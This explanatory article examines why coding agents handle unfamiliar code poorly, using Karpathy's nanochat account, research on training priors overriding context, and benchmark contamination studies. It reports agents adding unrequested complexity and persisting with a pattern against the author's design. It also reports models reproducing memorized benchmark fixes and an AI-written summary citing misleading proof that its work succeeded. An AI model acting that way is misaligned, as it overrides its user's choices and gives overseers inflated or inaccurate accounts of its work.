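# Why coding agents struggle with unusual and original code

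## Coding agents and the nanochat report

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and reads their output, repeating these steps until it reports the task done. The user gives it instructions in ordinary English. Such agents became everyday tools in 2025. The AI company Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, that February, and Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, called the release the most impactful event of the year. OpenAI's counterpart is Codex.

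Autocomplete, which predates coding agents, suggests the next few lines as a person writes code. The person can accept the suggestion with the tab key, edit it or keep typing. Autocomplete and agents may use much the same models, but agents do much more of the work. When autocomplete makes a suggestion, the programmer has already chosen the file, the place in the file and the first few characters, so the suggestion fills a small gap. An agent's output determines all of these, as well as how much code to add and what to do with the existing code.

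In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published a small codebase called nanochat and mentioned that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" in writing it. He had used autocomplete throughout. He tentatively attributed the agents' failure to nanochat looking too little like the code in the models' training data. Karpathy was not sceptical of AI-written code in general, and earlier that year he had coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by instructing a model and forgetting that the code exists. Most of the detail comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel within days of the release, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

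### How a model comes to know code

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. That text includes public code, so the weights come to roughly reflect how programmers usually write a login page or a sorting routine. Karpathy told Patel that compressing some 15 trillion tokens into a network of a few billion numbers leaves a "hazy recollection" of the documents. The model's context, which is the text in front of it while it works, acts more like working memory.

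Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training pushes it toward the attempts that earn a reward. In Karpathy's example, a model makes hundreds of attempts at a maths problem whose answer is in the back of the book. A few reach the right answer, and training makes every token in those few more likely, including any mistaken steps. For code, the reward can come from a program that runs tests. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks as the major new training stage of that year, one that took up computing power originally meant for pretraining. He adds that ability "spikes" near the tasks that laboratories can check this way.

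The training distribution is the range of examples in a model's training data and how often each kind appears. A model will reproduce a technique that appears in three million public repositories far more readily than one that appears in three, even though both are in its training data. Code can therefore be "off-distribution" to varying degrees, depending on how much it differs from what was common in training.

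### The codebase

nanochat trains a small chatbot from nothing. Karpathy told Patel that he wanted the simplest complete repository covering the whole process of building a ChatGPT clone. It cuts text into tokens, pretrains a model, trains it further for conversation, measures the result and serves it on a web page. On the day of release Willison (2025) described about 8,000 lines, mostly Python written with PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, plus a little Rust. Renting a machine with eight high-end GPUs for four hours, at about $100, yields a model of some 561 million parameters.

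Nanochat's low price attracted press coverage. Goldman (2025), in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*, presented it as one of a generation of small, cheap models. But the chatbot is weak, and Karpathy (2025), in the README of *nanochat*, compared talking to it to talking to a kindergartener. His main offering was the code, which he intended as the final project of a planned course called LLM101n. He suggested to Patel that learners put the repository on one monitor and rebuild it on the other, reading the code but not copying it.

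The nanochat code is meant to be studied, so its README promises "no giant configuration objects, model factories, or if-then-else monsters". A model factory is code that can assemble many different models from a list of settings. A general-purpose framework has good reason to include one, since its users want different things, but the factory gets in the way of a student who wants to see how one model works. An automatic summary in the README puts the project at 8,304 lines in 44 files. Karpathy also used the README to advertise for a volunteer to help run the project, whose duties would include rejecting vibe-coded contributions.

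The work took him "a bit more than a month". He did not think he had learned much from it, because he already knew how to build such a system. He spent the month building it and making it clean enough for other people to learn from.

### What Karpathy reported

Karpathy first gave his account on X, when someone asked how much of nanochat he had written by hand. He replied that it was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)", according to a Hacker News discussion that reproduces the reply. He said he had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times, but they had not worked well enough, and "possibly the repo is too far off the data distribution".

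In the interview he described three ways people program. Some write everything without language models, which he thought was probably a mistake by then. Others give an agent instructions and let it produce the code. He took a middle approach, using autocomplete but still writing a lot from scratch and remaining the program's architect. He argued that autocomplete takes less typing than describing a change in English. Moving the cursor to where the code belongs and typing its first few letters shows the model what he wants and where, and the model usually supplies the rest.

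He thought agents were good at boilerplate, the routine code that is nearly the same in many projects. nanochat had little of it, and he had three complaints about how agents handled the project. They fell back on common patterns, for instance by pushing him to use PyTorch's standard tool for synchronizing GPUs when he had written his own. They added complexity his code did not need, such as error handling suited to a commercial product. They also misunderstood the code and made changes that ignored assumptions the rest of the repository relied on. He said he could clean up their output, but that using them was "not net useful".

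Patel asked why a model would get nanochat's techniques wrong, even though they come from published papers, and public repositories probably contain working versions. "They know, but they don't fully know," Karpathy answered. He thought the models had some knowledge of a technique but failed to fit it into his repository, with his style and custom parts.

Agents did help him in two places. One was the report card that nanochat generates at the end of a training run, which collects the scores and other figures. He partly vibe-coded it because it was closer to boilerplate and nothing critical depended on it.

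The other was the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. nanochat learns its vocabulary by a method called byte pair encoding. The program starts with the 256 possible bytes, counts which two neighbouring tokens occur together most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Karpathy already had a Python version but wanted a faster one in Rust, a language he was fairly new to, so he let the models write some of it. He told Patel that he felt safer doing this because he fully understood the Python version and had tests. He later released the tokenizer as a separate package, *rustbpe*. In the accompanying note, he explains that the tests check the Rust code for equality with the Python, acknowledges "significant help" from ChatGPT and Claude Code, and apologizes in case some of the Rust is badly arranged.

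That apology complicates the contrast between the two languages. Karpathy could see at a glance when an agent's Python was bloated or out of style, but he was much less able to judge its Rust. The tests showed that the Rust code's output was correct, but a Rust expert might have found the code as irritating as Karpathy found the agents' Python. Rust is also widely used, with plenty of public code, and the tokenizer task had an exact reference to copy and tests that could catch mistakes. We can't tell which of these advantages explain the tokenizer's success.

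### Weighing the report

Karpathy's account is limited evidence, but he was well placed to give it. He knew every part of the codebase and how language models learn. He was also using Claude and Codex daily, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the problems he had. His complaint about GPU synchronization is specific, and he said the models kept returning to the same wrong suggestion.

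However, Karpathy was one programmer who tried agents "a few times". He published no prompts, session records or measure of time lost or saved. Willison (2025) identifies the tools as Claude Code and Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, but these names don't show which models he used. The *rustbpe* note names Claude Opus 4.5, but that model came out after the interview, so he can't have used it while writing nanochat. His report describes the agents of autumn 2025, and he soon changed his mind. Fortune (2026) reported that he reached a tipping point that December.

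When Karpathy called agents "net unhelpful", he was also comparing them with writing the code himself, and few people write this kind of code better. One Hacker News commenter had noticed that interface designers trust agents with algorithms but not interfaces, while algorithm specialists do the reverse. Another replied that both groups could be right: if models are mediocre at almost everything, they will always look worse than the user at whatever the user does best. Karpathy's experience fits this explanation well, since agents disappointed him in Python, where he is an expert, and pleased him in Rust, where he is not. A less practised programmer working on the same 8,000 lines might have benefited from an agent, although the code would probably have been longer.

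Karpathy had made some of his complaints before nanochat's release. *How Andrej Karpathy’s LLM Workflow is Redefining Developer Productivity* (Madan, 2025) summarizes a post he wrote that August about how he generally worked. Tab completion made up about 75% of his AI use. He objected that agents wrote too many try/catch blocks (code that intercepts errors), built overcomplicated abstractions and duplicated code where a small shared function would do. If agents pad code in general, nanochat's unusual design can hardly be the only reason they padded its code. The design may have made the padding more harmful, since brevity was the point of the project.

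Karpathy's explanation was a guess. He wrote "possibly" in the post on X, but in the interview he said outright that models misread his code because of "too much memory from all the typical ways of doing things". His examples show that the agents used the usual pattern, but not how much less trouble they would have had with ordinary code. The code's length is an unlikely alternative explanation, because the finished repository is roughly 83,000 tokens and the README recommends pasting all of it into a language model to ask questions. Karpathy did something similar during the project with GPT-5 Pro, a slower and stronger OpenAI model, and found the answers "surprisingly good compared to what existed a year ago". However, an agent may open only some of the files, so it may not have seen all the code even though it would fit in the model's context.

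A coding agent did succeed at a small task with the same repository on the day of its release. Willison wanted to run a trained nanochat model on a Mac, without the specialized GPUs the code was designed for. He pointed Claude Code at a copy of the repository and let it work until it had a script that did this. The result was easy to check, since the model either produced text or didn't, and the script didn't have to be good enough to teach from. This suggests that agents could work with nanochat's code well enough for some purposes. Karpathy needed something harder from them, because he wanted additions that he would be content to leave in the repository.

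Some of the press made more of the episode than Karpathy had. Tangermann wrote in *Inventor of Vibe Coding Admits He Hand-Coded His New Project* that Karpathy had seemingly fallen out of love with his creation. But Karpathy had recommended vibe coding for "throwaway weekend projects" from the start, as Gizmodo noted, and nanochat was not a throwaway project. In his December review, he still listed things he had vibe-coded that year, including the Rust tokenizer.

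### Five ways code can be unfamiliar

Readers of the original post disagreed about whether nanochat was off-distribution. Some on Hacker News thought it was fairly novel and weren't surprised that agents were little help with a codebase meant to be both very short and good for teaching. Others replied that the mathematics and concepts were well understood. The README gives this second view some support, since it describes most of the code as "fairly vanilla PyTorch". One commenter suggested that both views could be right, because familiar ideas in an unusual combination can still make a statistically rare text, and a model's output then drifts back toward the common version.

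Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Code can be unlike the training data in at least five respects.

| Kind of unfamiliarity | What was rare or absent in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code in the programming language itself | A programmer's own typed version of Lua, where models kept writing a colon in place of an equals sign |
| Library | The package, or its current version | A new release that has replaced functions common in older code |
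| Private conventions | Rules and helper code that exist only inside one project | nanochat's own routine for synchronizing GPUs |
| Structure or style | This way of arranging otherwise ordinary code | A full chatbot pipeline with no configuration layer |
| Underlying idea | The method that the code carries out | A new algorithm for training neural networks |

The remedies differ too. In the Hacker News thread that the Lua case comes from, another programmer replied that he had got a model to write a different obscure language by pointing it to the documentation. Documentation can help with a new library in the same way. Private conventions are harder because often nobody has written them down. An agent has to work them out from the surrounding code, while what it learned in pretraining favours the way other projects do it.

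The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, sorted the competition's record-setting changes by how novel the ideas were. Imported ideas come straight from a paper or library, as when a contestant switched to the Flash Attention 3 library. Adapted ideas significantly modify existing work, as when a contestant took a pattern of connections from an older type of network and applied it to the type behind language models. Invented ideas originated in the competition. METR's examples include Muon, an optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Calling Muon invented is debatable, because a speedrun participant on Hacker News credited its core to an earlier theoretical paper, and the speedrun with making it work in practice.

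Nanochat is unusual in only some of the ways listed in the table. Python and PyTorch are both very common, although Karpathy did complain that agents called outdated functions. Most of the ideas came from earlier work. According to the README, nanochat borrows many of them from the speedrun, and Muon, one of the newest, had been public for about a year. The rare parts were the way these ideas were put together and the conventions Karpathy had made up for himself. In the interview he went further and said that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", which he gave as a reason for his longer AI timelines. Nanochat is limited evidence for that claim, because the claim is about new ideas and nanochat contained few of them.

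## How common patterns override the code in front of the model

Karpathy claims that models misread his code because they remember too much ordinary code. This is easier to test than his claim about new ideas, because researchers can tell a model something in its instructions that conflicts with what its training suggests, then count how often it follows each.

### How a model combines memory and context

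A language model writes code one token at a time. It passes everything in its context, including any files an agent has opened, through a stack of layers. Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones, so a name defined at the top of a file can affect a line far below. The layers also apply associations learned in training, such as which line of PyTorch usually follows another. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

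A model's prior is the set of probabilities it would assign without the particular code in front of it. The context, which includes that code, changes those probabilities, but no rule makes it override the prior. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on question answering that partly separated the two. Switching off certain "memory heads" or "context heads", which are parts of the attention mechanism, could change how a model responded when its instructions contradicted what it had learned.

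What a coding agent learned in training usually doesn't conflict with the code in its context. For example, nanochat keeps one version of its model in a variable named `orig_model`, and an agent that has read this line will normally use the name correctly, because training gives it little reason to expect a different one. Errors arise when training strongly favours one continuation and the context supports another. The agent is most likely to follow its training if the usual pattern is extremely common, or if the evidence against it is faint, ambiguous or in a file the agent hasn't read. Mistakes also reinforce themselves, because once the agent has wrongly imported a common tool, that line becomes part of the context and makes the usual next lines more likely.

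Patel estimated in the interview that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text and 320 kilobytes per token of context, a 35-million-fold difference, so a shortage of memory for the context is not the cause. But the file in the context is a single example, and the common pattern may have appeared in training many thousands of times. Karpathy suggested that models might do better with less memory. He hoped that researchers would find ways to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep the "cognitive core", his term for its strategies for solving problems.

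### Averaging gradients across eight GPUs

The GPU synchronization dispute is the one case Karpathy described in enough detail to check. Each of nanochat's eight GPUs holds a full copy of the model and, with the default settings, processes its own 65,536 tokens per step. From these it computes a gradient, a list with one number for each weight, which shows how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. If the eight GPUs compute gradients g₁ to g₈, the training step should use their average:

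ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

Since the eight shares are equal in size, ḡ is the gradient for all 524,288 tokens together. The copies of the model stay identical as long as every GPU updates its weights from ḡ. If each GPU used only its own gradient, the copies would diverge.

PyTorch's standard tool for this job is DistributedDataParallel, or DDP. The programmer wraps the model in it once and writes the rest of the loop much as for a single GPU:

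```python
model = DDP(model, device_ids=[local_rank])

loss = model(x, y)
loss.backward()     # DDP averages the gradients during this call
optimizer.step()    # every GPU makes the same update
```

`backward()` computes gradients from the model's last layer to its first. As *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains, DDP has the GPUs exchange the gradients that are ready while still computing the others, which hides much of the communication time. When `backward()` returns, every GPU holds ḡ, and an ordinary optimizer can use it to update the weights.

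nanochat has no such wrapper. In drixo's copy of an early training script, *nanochatt / scripts /base_train.py*, `backward()` leaves each GPU with only its own gradient. The averaging happens later, when the script calls the optimizer's `step()`. Simplified to a single block of weights `p`, the code inside that call does this:

```python
# inside optimizer.step()
dist.reduce_scatter_tensor(grad_slice, p.grad, op=dist.ReduceOp.AVG)
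update(p_slice, grad_slice)               # this GPU's eighth of p
dist.all_gather_into_tensor(p, p_slice)   # collect all eight pieces
```

The first line averages the eight gradients but gives each GPU only one eighth of the result. Each GPU updates the matching eighth of the weights, and the last line gives every GPU the finished pieces. Muon, the newer of nanochat's two optimizers, needs a whole matrix at once, so its version assigns each matrix to one GPU. Both versions use the same ḡ as DDP, but they use less memory because each GPU stores the optimizer's running averages only for its own share of the weights, whereas the usual DDP setup keeps a full set on every GPU.

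Adding DDP would have been mostly redundant. Every GPU would have entered `step()` already holding ḡ, and the average of eight copies of ḡ is ḡ. The GPUs would have sent roughly twice as much data to compute the same average. The wrapper also hides a model's custom methods, so the script's later calls to `model.estimate_flops()` and `model.setup_optimizers()` would have failed until someone changed them or moved the wrapper below them.

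DDP would have changed the results in one respect. Between `backward()` and `step()`, the script limits the length of the gradient to 1, a safeguard known as clipping. Without DDP, each GPU clips its own gradient before the gradients are averaged, whereas with DDP the script would clip the average. For example, if two GPUs had gradients of 3 and −1 for a single weight, clipping first would turn them into 1 and −1, which average to 0. Averaging first would give 1, which needs no clipping. Clipping the average is more usual, so an agent could reasonably have objected to the script's order, but nothing Karpathy told Patel suggests that the agents did. The settings in drixo's copy of a later version, *nanochat-train / scripts /base_train.py*, no longer include clipping, and that script doesn't wrap the model in DDP either.

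### Why the missing wrapper was misleading

In most repositories, a program that trains on several GPUs without a DDP wrapper has a bug. PyTorch's tutorial wraps the model, and the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* lists the wrapper among six main differences between DDP training and a single-machine run. If a programmer forgets it and puts nothing in its place, eight GPUs train eight separate models, each on an eighth of the data. The program doesn't crash, the error still goes down, and a typical script saves the first GPU's model and discards the other seven. A careful reviewer should flag this, so Karpathy's agents, which he described as "very concerned", were doing what would have been right in almost any other repository.

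Some of the variable names in nanochat's own code were also misleading. The training script has variables named `ddp`, `ddp_rank` and `ddp_world_size`, although it never uses the DDP wrapper. Karpathy had used the same naming style in nanoGPT, the older project from which nanochat takes its name, and nanoGPT did use the wrapper. A guide to nanoGPT titled *distributed training* shows the line `if ddp:` followed by the line that wraps the model. A model trained on nanoGPT and its many copies would be likely to predict the second line after the first, so the pattern that interfered may have come partly from Karpathy's own earlier code.

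At least one published guide to nanochat contains the same mistake the agents made. On the documentation site Mintlify, nanochat's *distributed training* page states that DDP averages the gradients automatically and that the model stays synchronized "without explicit communication code". The page also links to the optimizer file, which contains that communication code. It names no author, so the error may have come from a person or a model.

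### A toy calculation

Bayes' rule shows how a strong prior can outweigh a good deal of contrary evidence. The calculation starts with the odds between two explanations. Each new cue then multiplies or divides those odds by how many times more likely the cue is under one explanation than under the other.

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the odds are 1000 to 1 that a PyTorch project using several GPUs relies on DDP rather than a custom routine. The agent then finds five cues that favour a custom routine.

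| Cue | Where it is | Times likelier with a custom routine | Odds for DDP afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no DDP wrapper | Training script | 2 | 500 to 1 |
| The script asks the model to set up special optimizers | Training script | 4 | 125 to 1 |
| One optimizer is named DistMuon | Optimizer file | 5 | 25 to 1 |
| The optimizer calls a function that averages gradients | Optimizer file | 10 | 2.5 to 1 |
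| A comment states that it "performs its own distributed synchronization" | Optimizer file | 25 | 1 to 10 |

Reversing the odds takes all five cues. The missing wrapper is weak evidence because the code would look the same if someone had forgotten it. The comment is the strongest evidence, since hardly anyone would write it in a project that relied on DDP.

An agent that opens only the training script stops at odds of 125 to 1 in favor of DDP, or 99.2% confidence. The three best cues are elsewhere in the repository, so they don't affect its estimate. The variables named `ddp` would raise the odds back to 250 to 1 if such names are twice as likely in a project that uses DDP. High confidence also gives the agent little reason to open another file and check.

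A model can also read everything and still get it wrong if it gives the cues too little weight. Together, the five cues should divide the odds in favor of DDP by 10,000. If the model divided by only the square root of each cue's proper factor, the odds would fall by a factor of 100, and DDP would still be favored 10 to 1. This would look much like what Karpathy described, where agents returned to DDP even though they could have read his own routine. Without session records, we can't tell whether his agents underrated the optimizer code or never opened it.

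Real models do not multiply odds this way, and real cues overlap. For example, the comment and the function call in the table contain the same information, so the second one should count for less. Still, the calculation suggests why autocomplete may have suited Karpathy better. If he put his cursor inside the optimizer and typed `dist.red`, those letters were a very strong cue, because a programmer who relied on DDP would have no reason to type them there.

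A later agent did find the evidence, according to an AI-written summary that lzwjava posted in *Hermes Debug*. The agent was setting up a newer version of nanochat to train across a desktop and a laptop. It searched the code for DistributedDataParallel, found no use of it, traced the synchronization to the optimizer and left the wrapper out. The summary cites a rise from 45 to 89 tokens per second with two processes as proof that the synchronization worked, but two processes that never communicated would also have doubled the speed. This is a single case from a weak source, but it illustrates how easy the remedy can be, because a text search takes seconds and leads directly to the cues in the optimizer file.

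### Early experiments with altered rules

Two studies from 2023 measured what happens when the context changes a rule that is nearly universal in training data. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) used Python's ability to reassign the names of built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` returns the length of a list and `len` displays text. The researchers put a line like this before each of 1,000 functions from 559 public repositories, then made two versions of the code that followed, one that respected the swap and one that ignored it.

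They then measured which version each model assigned a higher probability. Every model in this test, including several from the GPT-3 family, assigned it to the wrong version every time. The makers of the chat models did not release these probabilities, so the researchers showed those models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%, although guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 did not write the correct code even when given hints over several rounds of conversation.

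The researchers concluded that language models were "unsuitable for tasks that statistically deviate from their training data", but this claim is broader than their test supports. Almost no one swaps `len` and `print` in real code, so the experiment tested a single cue against one of the strongest priors a model has about Python. The functions also came from public repositories, so some models may have seen the original versions in training. A project such as nanochat is unusual in milder ways and contains many cues. Still, the result shows that a model can follow common patterns even when its context contains an unambiguous instruction to do otherwise.

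In that experiment, a model might have failed because it didn't understand what the swap meant. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 kinds of task that models did well and changed one assumption in each, such as doing arithmetic in base 9 or playing chess with the knights and bishops exchanged. For programming, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Besides testing the models on full programs, they asked very simple questions about list positions to see whether the models had understood the new rule.

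The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the normal ones, so they had some general skill along with habits tied to the usual version of the task. This resembles Karpathy's remark that models "know, but they don't fully know". The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because counting from 1 means adjusting every list position in a program, and an experienced Python programmer would sometimes slip too. But MATLAB and R both count from 1, so the rule was unusual only because the code otherwise looked like Python.

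### Outdated functions

Library updates create the same conflict outside experiments. Developers rename functions, change the arguments they accept and remove old ones, while a model's weights still reflect the versions in its training data. Programmers often keep using old functions for years after developers deprecate them, or advise against their use, and the internet still has more examples of the old form than of the new.

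Bae and colleagues tested whether models stop using a function or operator when told it is deprecated. They gave three small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, standard Python exercises and recorded which functions and operators each one used. Then they set the same exercises again with a statement that one of those functions or operators was deprecated. All three models kept using it in the great majority of cases. They were least likely to stop using operators such as the plus sign, which was arguably sensible, since the statement was false and Python is very unlikely to remove its plus sign. When the notice also named a replacement function, the answers that followed the instruction were correct less often than when it only announced the deprecation.

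The same researchers also ran a test with facts, and the results support the idea that frequency matters. They gave the models false statements, in the same format, about the capitals of countries and the winners of Olympic events. The models mostly answered from memory on capitals but mostly accepted the false statements about Olympic winners. The researchers inferred that capitals come up much more often in training text, but they did not measure the difference.

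In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) used real changes, which gives a better picture of ordinary programming. They collected 270 updates to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, when training for most of the models they tested had ended. In a typical notice, they told the model that SciPy had removed its `histogram` function from the main package and that the model should use NumPy's version instead. They asked 11 models for a short program that used each updated function. They first checked whether each program adopted the change, and then whether the programs that did would run.

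With only the notice, the models adopted the change 74.64% of the time, and 42.55% of those programs ran. These averages suggest that a little under a third of all attempts succeeded. When the researchers added the full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66.36%. Asking the models to reason first or to check a draft against the documentation raised it by about another 11%, and checking the draft helped more. In terms of the toy calculation, rereading the documentation with the old function in mind may give the same cue more weight.

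But common patterns explain only some of these failures. Where a program did not adopt the change, it used the old function in 16.4% of cases and left out the updated one in 42.1%. In 97 of the 270 updates the function was entirely new, so the model had no older version to fall back on. Many programs that did adopt the change failed because the model passed the wrong inputs or invented behaviour the function doesn't have. These errors point to unfamiliarity with the function. Karpathy's agents may have had this problem too, but his account of "too much memory" doesn't cover it.

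Often the only cue is a version number in the list of packages a project needs. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested whether models adjust to it and found most of them "version-oblivious". Accuracy fell for newer library versions on functions that had changed but stayed nearly flat on functions that hadn't, so it's unlikely that questions about newer versions were just harder. However, a version number helps only if the model has already learned what changed in that version, so this test can't distinguish models that fail to use that information from models that never learned it. Ashik and colleagues supplied the missing information, so their study can better separate the two.

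The old function can also come from the context. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs both with deprecated functions allowed and with them not allowed. When writing new code, the best customized model scored about 32% with deprecated functions allowed and 27% with them not allowed. When moving existing code to a different version, it scored 80.49% and 50.00%. In the second task the model starts from existing code, so it can produce the same outdated line by copying that code or by recalling its training. An agent in a half-modernized repository is in a similar position, so following the context more faithfully would not always improve its code.

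### Choosing a library

When the instructions don't name a library, nothing in them counteracts the model's preference for common ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) recorded which Python libraries models chose for a set of benchmark tasks. All the models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most, clearly ahead of the fourth library. These are often good choices, so agreement alone doesn't show a mistake. However, when asked for the opening code of five new projects, the models made some odd choices. Qwen-2.5-Coder imported TensorFlow, a neural network library, for a database project, and several models imported NumPy or pandas for distributed computing. The closed commercial models varied their choices more than the open ones, so a strong preference for the same few libraries is not inevitable.

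An experienced programmer who notices such a choice early can correct it with one sentence. In an existing project the choice is already made, but it may be visible only in files the agent hasn't opened. Karpathy has since addressed one such case in the README of *nanochat*. He states that the project does not use `torch.amp.autocast`, PyTorch's usual tool for calculating at lower precision, and explains what it does instead, but he gives no similar warning about DDP.

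### Larger and newer models

If memory competes with context, larger models could handle unusual code better or worse. A larger model remembers more, which strengthens its bias toward common patterns, but it should also be better at using what it reads. The experiments show both effects.

| Experiment | What happened with larger models |
|---|---|
| Swapped Python functions, GPT-3 and OPT (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Worse: they favoured the wrong code more strongly |
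| Swapped Python functions, CodeGen (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Little change |
| Swapped Python functions, Claude chat models (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Better, but still below 20% |
| False facts, Llama (Bae and colleagues) | Worse: they relied more on memory |
| Functions labelled deprecated, Llama (Bae and colleagues) | Better, though memory still won most of the time |
| Real library updates (Ashik and colleagues) | More likely to adopt the change, but no consistent gain in programs that ran |

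Size helped more often when the models wrote code than when they answered factual questions. Bae and colleagues also found signs that models represent the conflict internally. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity during factual questions to detect whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt. On code, the classifier's accuracy stayed near 50% in most layers but reached 80.65% in some layers of the largest model. That suggests this model's internal activity indicated which source it was following, even when it followed the wrong one.

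There is less evidence on newer models. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 39.9% of 116 version-specific Python problems with ten attempts at each. Ashik and colleagues report that leading models reached 48% to 51% on a successor test, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025). The problems and scoring differ, so these figures show at most a modest improvement. Most of the models in *LibEvoBench* (June 2026) still paid little attention to the version. The 11 models in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (April 2026), including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, were already old when the paper appeared. The study used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, to extract the library changes. The paper's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

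In most of these experiments, the model also gave only a single answer, and *LibEvoBench* deliberately withheld tools. A coding agent can search the repository and run what it writes. If it calls a function that no longer exists, Python reports an error, which gives the model a much stronger cue than a version number. But running the code reveals only the habits that cause errors. A deprecated function usually still works, perhaps with a warning. If an agent had added a DDP wrapper to nanochat below the lines it would break, the chatbot would have trained without any error message, but more slowly and with code that Karpathy didn't want.

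## How far performance falls on unfamiliar code

The experiments with altered rules were too artificial to show how much worse agents perform on unfamiliar code in ordinary work. Researchers have estimated this drop by comparing scores on public and private repositories, on tasks older and newer than a model's training data, and on common and very rare programming languages.

A ten-point gap matters more for a model that scores 20% than for one that scores 90%. The relative drop takes this into account:

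relative drop = (familiar score − unfamiliar score) / familiar score

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks from public and private repositories. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, a relative drop of about 39%.

Unfamiliar code is only one possible cause of a drop like this. The model may have memorized answers to some of the public tasks, which would raise its score on them. The private tasks may also be harder.

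### Memorized answers

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. It differs from ordinary familiarity with code. A model familiar with Django, a popular web framework, may be able to fix a new Django bug, whereas a contaminated model can reproduce the fix that Django's developers wrote.

The risk is high for SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from resolved bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python repositories. A model receives the report or request and the code from before the change, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review many of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

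OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) blames faulty tests and contamination. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

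To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference fix and 15 turns to draw details from each model, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. All three could reproduce a fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers to change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

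This method is limited because a model may have seen a task and still fail to recite it, and a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task anyway. Researchers can also search training data for text that overlaps with the benchmark, but outsiders can't do this for closed models.

Faulty tests can also reveal contamination, because a model that passes them may be using information that the task description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

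Later scores raise the same suspicion. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of the roughly 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed some of the missing details or remembered them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

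### Public and private repositories

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, designed SWE-bench Pro to reduce contamination. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source repositories, and the 276 commercial tasks come from 18 private startup codebases. The other 858 tasks, from 12 different open-source repositories, are kept unpublished for use as a later check. The reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

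The public repositories all use licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage developers from training models on the code, but the licences don't prevent it. The commercial code is a better test of unfamiliarity, since it was never on the public internet.

The table shows models with comparable scores on both sets. The 2025 scores come from Deng and colleagues. The 2026 public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, and the 2026 commercial scores come from Morph's copy of Scale's private leaderboard, accessed in September.

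| Model | Public | Commercial | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 39% |
| GPT-5, medium effort (2025) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 17.6% | 9.1% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (2025) | 13.5% | 10.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 4.9% | 3.6% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 16% |
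| GPT-5.4, xhigh effort (2026) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 27% |
| Muse Spark (2026) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 9% |

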